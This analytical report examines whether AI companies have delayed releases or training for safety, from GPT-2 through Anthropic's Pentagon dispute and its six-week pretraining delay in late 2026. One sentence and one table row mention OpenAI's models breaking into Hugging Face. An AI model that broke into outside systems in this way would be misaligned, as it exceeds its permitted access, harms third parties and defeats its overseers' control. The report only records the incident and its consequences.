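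OpenAI's Charter had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but no written rule required the nine-month delay. OpenAI kept training models, and in May 2020 it announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. The delay did OpenAI little harm because it had no product to sell, though some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The delay also didn't keep the technology from others for long. In August 2019, two young computer scientists published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI later made keeping models private part of its business by selling access to GPT-3 without publishing it.

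Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because the company did not want to speed up the field by showing what the model could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that its lead over publicly available models had shrunk.

Holding back Claude may have been the most expensive release delay. Anthropic gave up its chance to be first, and by one estimate ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But nobody knows how well an earlier Claude would have done. Anthropic was small and had few computers to spare, so it might have struggled to serve the public. It also ended the delay once a rival had gone ahead, so the case is good evidence that Anthropic would wait when it thought it was in front, but not that it would wait while others overtook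 it.

### Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the level 3 safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy because it could not rule out that the model had met the threshold for helping with biological and chemical weapons. Under the policy, that uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* overstates this by describing them as protections for models that had met the threshold.

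This is the clearest case of a written rule changing what a company did. Anthropic added filters to block requests for help with such weapons and tightened its security against theft. But it announced the safeguards and released the model on the same day, so it did not visibly hold anything back. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the filters made up close to 5% of the cost of answering users for some models. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to pay, since business customers want a supplier that takes security seriously.

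Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly in April 2026, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it only to about fifty organisations, most of which build or maintain important systems, so that they could repair the flaws first. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

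The company continued to train stronger models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that by 1 December the company listed a later version, Mythos 5.2, among its publicly available models. It has not published an estimate of the sales it gave up in the meantime. It was also short of computing power that spring and might have had to ration such an expensive model anyway. Its warning that the model was too good at hacking to sell freely probably also impressed large companies more than most advertisements could have.

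### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic took a larger commercial risk over how the American military could use Claude. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

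Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until the end of that week to agree. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with links to hostile states. The label stops military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

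The contract was worth about one day of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reached that autumn. The label was a bigger threat because it could drive away other customers. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions might reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The refusal also won Anthropic some customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend.

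Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. Both rulings covered only what the government could do while the cases continued. In May Anthropic was not among the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks.

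Anthropic's leaders therefore kept a promise when the government put heavy pressure on them to break it. This counts in their favour, and it makes it harder to argue that they give way whenever a principle becomes expensive. But a limit on use tests something different from a promise to stop building:

- Anthropic lost sales but could still train its next model, so it lost no ground in research. A training halt costs a company both.
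- The trigger was obvious, because a customer asked for a use that Anthropic had ruled out. A company deciding whether to halt training has to interpret uncertain tests of its own model.
- Many staff and customers admired the refusal. They might not admire a long halt that lowered the value of their shares or delayed a product they wanted.

The two kinds of promise are separate. On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published a version of its policy that dropped its promise to pause even if rivals kept going.

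### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

Just before Anthropic's stock market listing, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of that report, does not specify which part. Anthropic's prospectus amendment of 10 November, quoted by Zinner, suggests it was the threshold for automated AI research.

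Meeting the research threshold doesn't automatically require Anthropic to stop or slow down, so it has a weaker effect than what happened in May 2025, when the company switched on a fixed set of safeguards. The word "activated" makes the two events sound alike.

Some outsiders thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Cotra (2026) reached that view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, four days before the amendment, after reading the public version of an assessment by her colleagues at METR. But the public could check little of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

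The day before the listing, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In it, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in pursuing recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. The institute argued that Anthropic warned the public about such AI while pitching it to investors. It cited a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic promised investors an "algorithm for AI self-teaching", and Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wanted Anthropic to stop this work immediately and push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

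Tegmark and Aguirre had also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a joint declaration that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Other signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, MIRI president Nate Soares, and Oliver Hart, one of the two economists who developed the idea of amoral drift. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objected to the gap between Anthropic's reputation for safety and its conduct.

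The statement accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is an unfair description of the largest change, which Anthropic announced publicly in February. The accusation of racing is harder to answer because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

### The delay announced on 30 November

Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

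The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend) and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

Some news reports confused this with a release delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described six extra weeks before a model's public release, but he also quoted Amodei's account of two other measures. Anthropic had in fact done three separate things:

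- It put off training the next generation, for at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It gave no end date.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

During the delay, Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued smaller research projects. Rojas reported that Amodei expected these projects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in the preceding months, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The transfers may matter more than the delay, since they could slow the company's research long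 after January.

No published rule appears to have required the delay. Amodei described it as a new, higher standard the company had chosen, not as a result of meeting the research threshold. The delay also went beyond what investors had reason to expect, since Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

The critics' statement may have affected how Amodei presented the delay, but it probably did not cause the delay. If pretraining was due to begin in November, Anthropic probably decided to wait before the statement appeared on the 18th, or at about the same time.

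A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a less flattering explanation, asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Anthropic had released new models in September, October and November, so a gap before the next big training run would not be strange. The evidence that training was due to start in November is Amodei's own statement. Another commenter replied that if such a public claim were false, an employee would be tempted to expose it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question if the company let them compare its earlier training schedule with its computer records.

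### What six weeks cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. He did not estimate its financial cost.

Investors did not seem to think the delay would cost Anthropic much. The share price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before the announcement (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). It rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45 (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

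The one-day rise in Anthropic's share price does not show that investors reward restraint. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were moving sharply. That weekend, Nolan reported unconfirmed rumours that the company had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, which some buyers might have taken as a sign of its technical lead. Others might have hoped that the new rules Amodei was proposing would hold back competitors, or may have thought six weeks too short to matter. We cannot tell from one day's trading which of these explanations is right, or how investors would react to a six-month halt.

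The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that the six-week delay would do little for safety. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group estimated that it would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days (about 5–7% of the delay), though it thought its model slightly understated the effect. The estimate is low mainly because research continues during the wait, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

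This may be consistent with Amodei's expectation of recovering only part of the lost time. He was describing the schedule for one model, while the forecasters were estimating when dangerous abilities would arrive. A company can lose several weeks of sales from a delay that postpones those abilities by only a few days.

The forecasters rated Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for using new models in research more highly. They expected it to delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. They preferred to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that restricting research can achieve more than moving the start of one training run.

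In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputed Amodei's broader claim about giving up revenue for the mission. He thought Anthropic only sometimes accepted a near-term cost to do the right thing, and he called the standard it sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

### Has any company halted training because a safety condition failed?

The table includes OpenAI's training halt in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

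| Case | What the company held back | Did a written rule require it? | Did training continue? | Known cost | Possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model, for nine months | No | Yes | Little, with no product to sell | Publicity |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Public release, for about a year | No | No halt announced | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | Too small to serve the public |
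| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Nothing; it added safeguards | Yes | Yes | Filters costing up to about 5% of running costs for some models | Customers value security |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release, for some months | No | Yes | Lost sales, and up to $100 million in free use | Shortage of computers; publicity |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Two military uses, with no end date | Yes, Anthropic's own limits on use | Yes | A contract worth up to $200 million, and possibly billions in other sales | Support from staff and the public |
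| OpenAI, summer 2026 | One form of training for two weeks, and its largest run for longer | Not clearly; it began before any Critical rating | In part | Not published | Avoiding another damaging break-in |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026–27 | The start of pretraining, for at least six weeks | No | Smaller projects did | Part of its lead; the shares rose | A natural gap between models; reputation |

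No leading company is publicly known to have halted all work on a stronger model because the model met a stopping condition written in advance. OpenAI came closest, but it stopped only part of its training and restarted its largest run before confirming Astra's Critical rating.

Anthropic's delay is the other near match. The company judged that its security and alignment were not good enough for the next model and postponed training it, roughly as it had promised in 2023. But it chose the standard only when it made the decision, without a published test, and nobody outside the company could have required it to wait. Anthropic had disclosed one earlier delay of this kind, over model theft, in its prospectus.

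Companies may have halted other runs without telling anyone. They also had few occasions to apply their strictest rules, because OpenAI had no model at the Critical level before 2026 and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the higher levels. The record shows that leading companies will interrupt training for a few weeks when they decide how long to wait and when it is safe to resume, but it doesn't show that a company would refuse to halt when its rule required it.

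Anthropic's decision in January 2027 could be more revealing than its original delay. If its security is still not good enough, it will have to either wait longer while rivals train or start anyway. Anthropic has not published the security standard it wants to reach, so if it starts on time, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was ready or was unwilling to wait longer.
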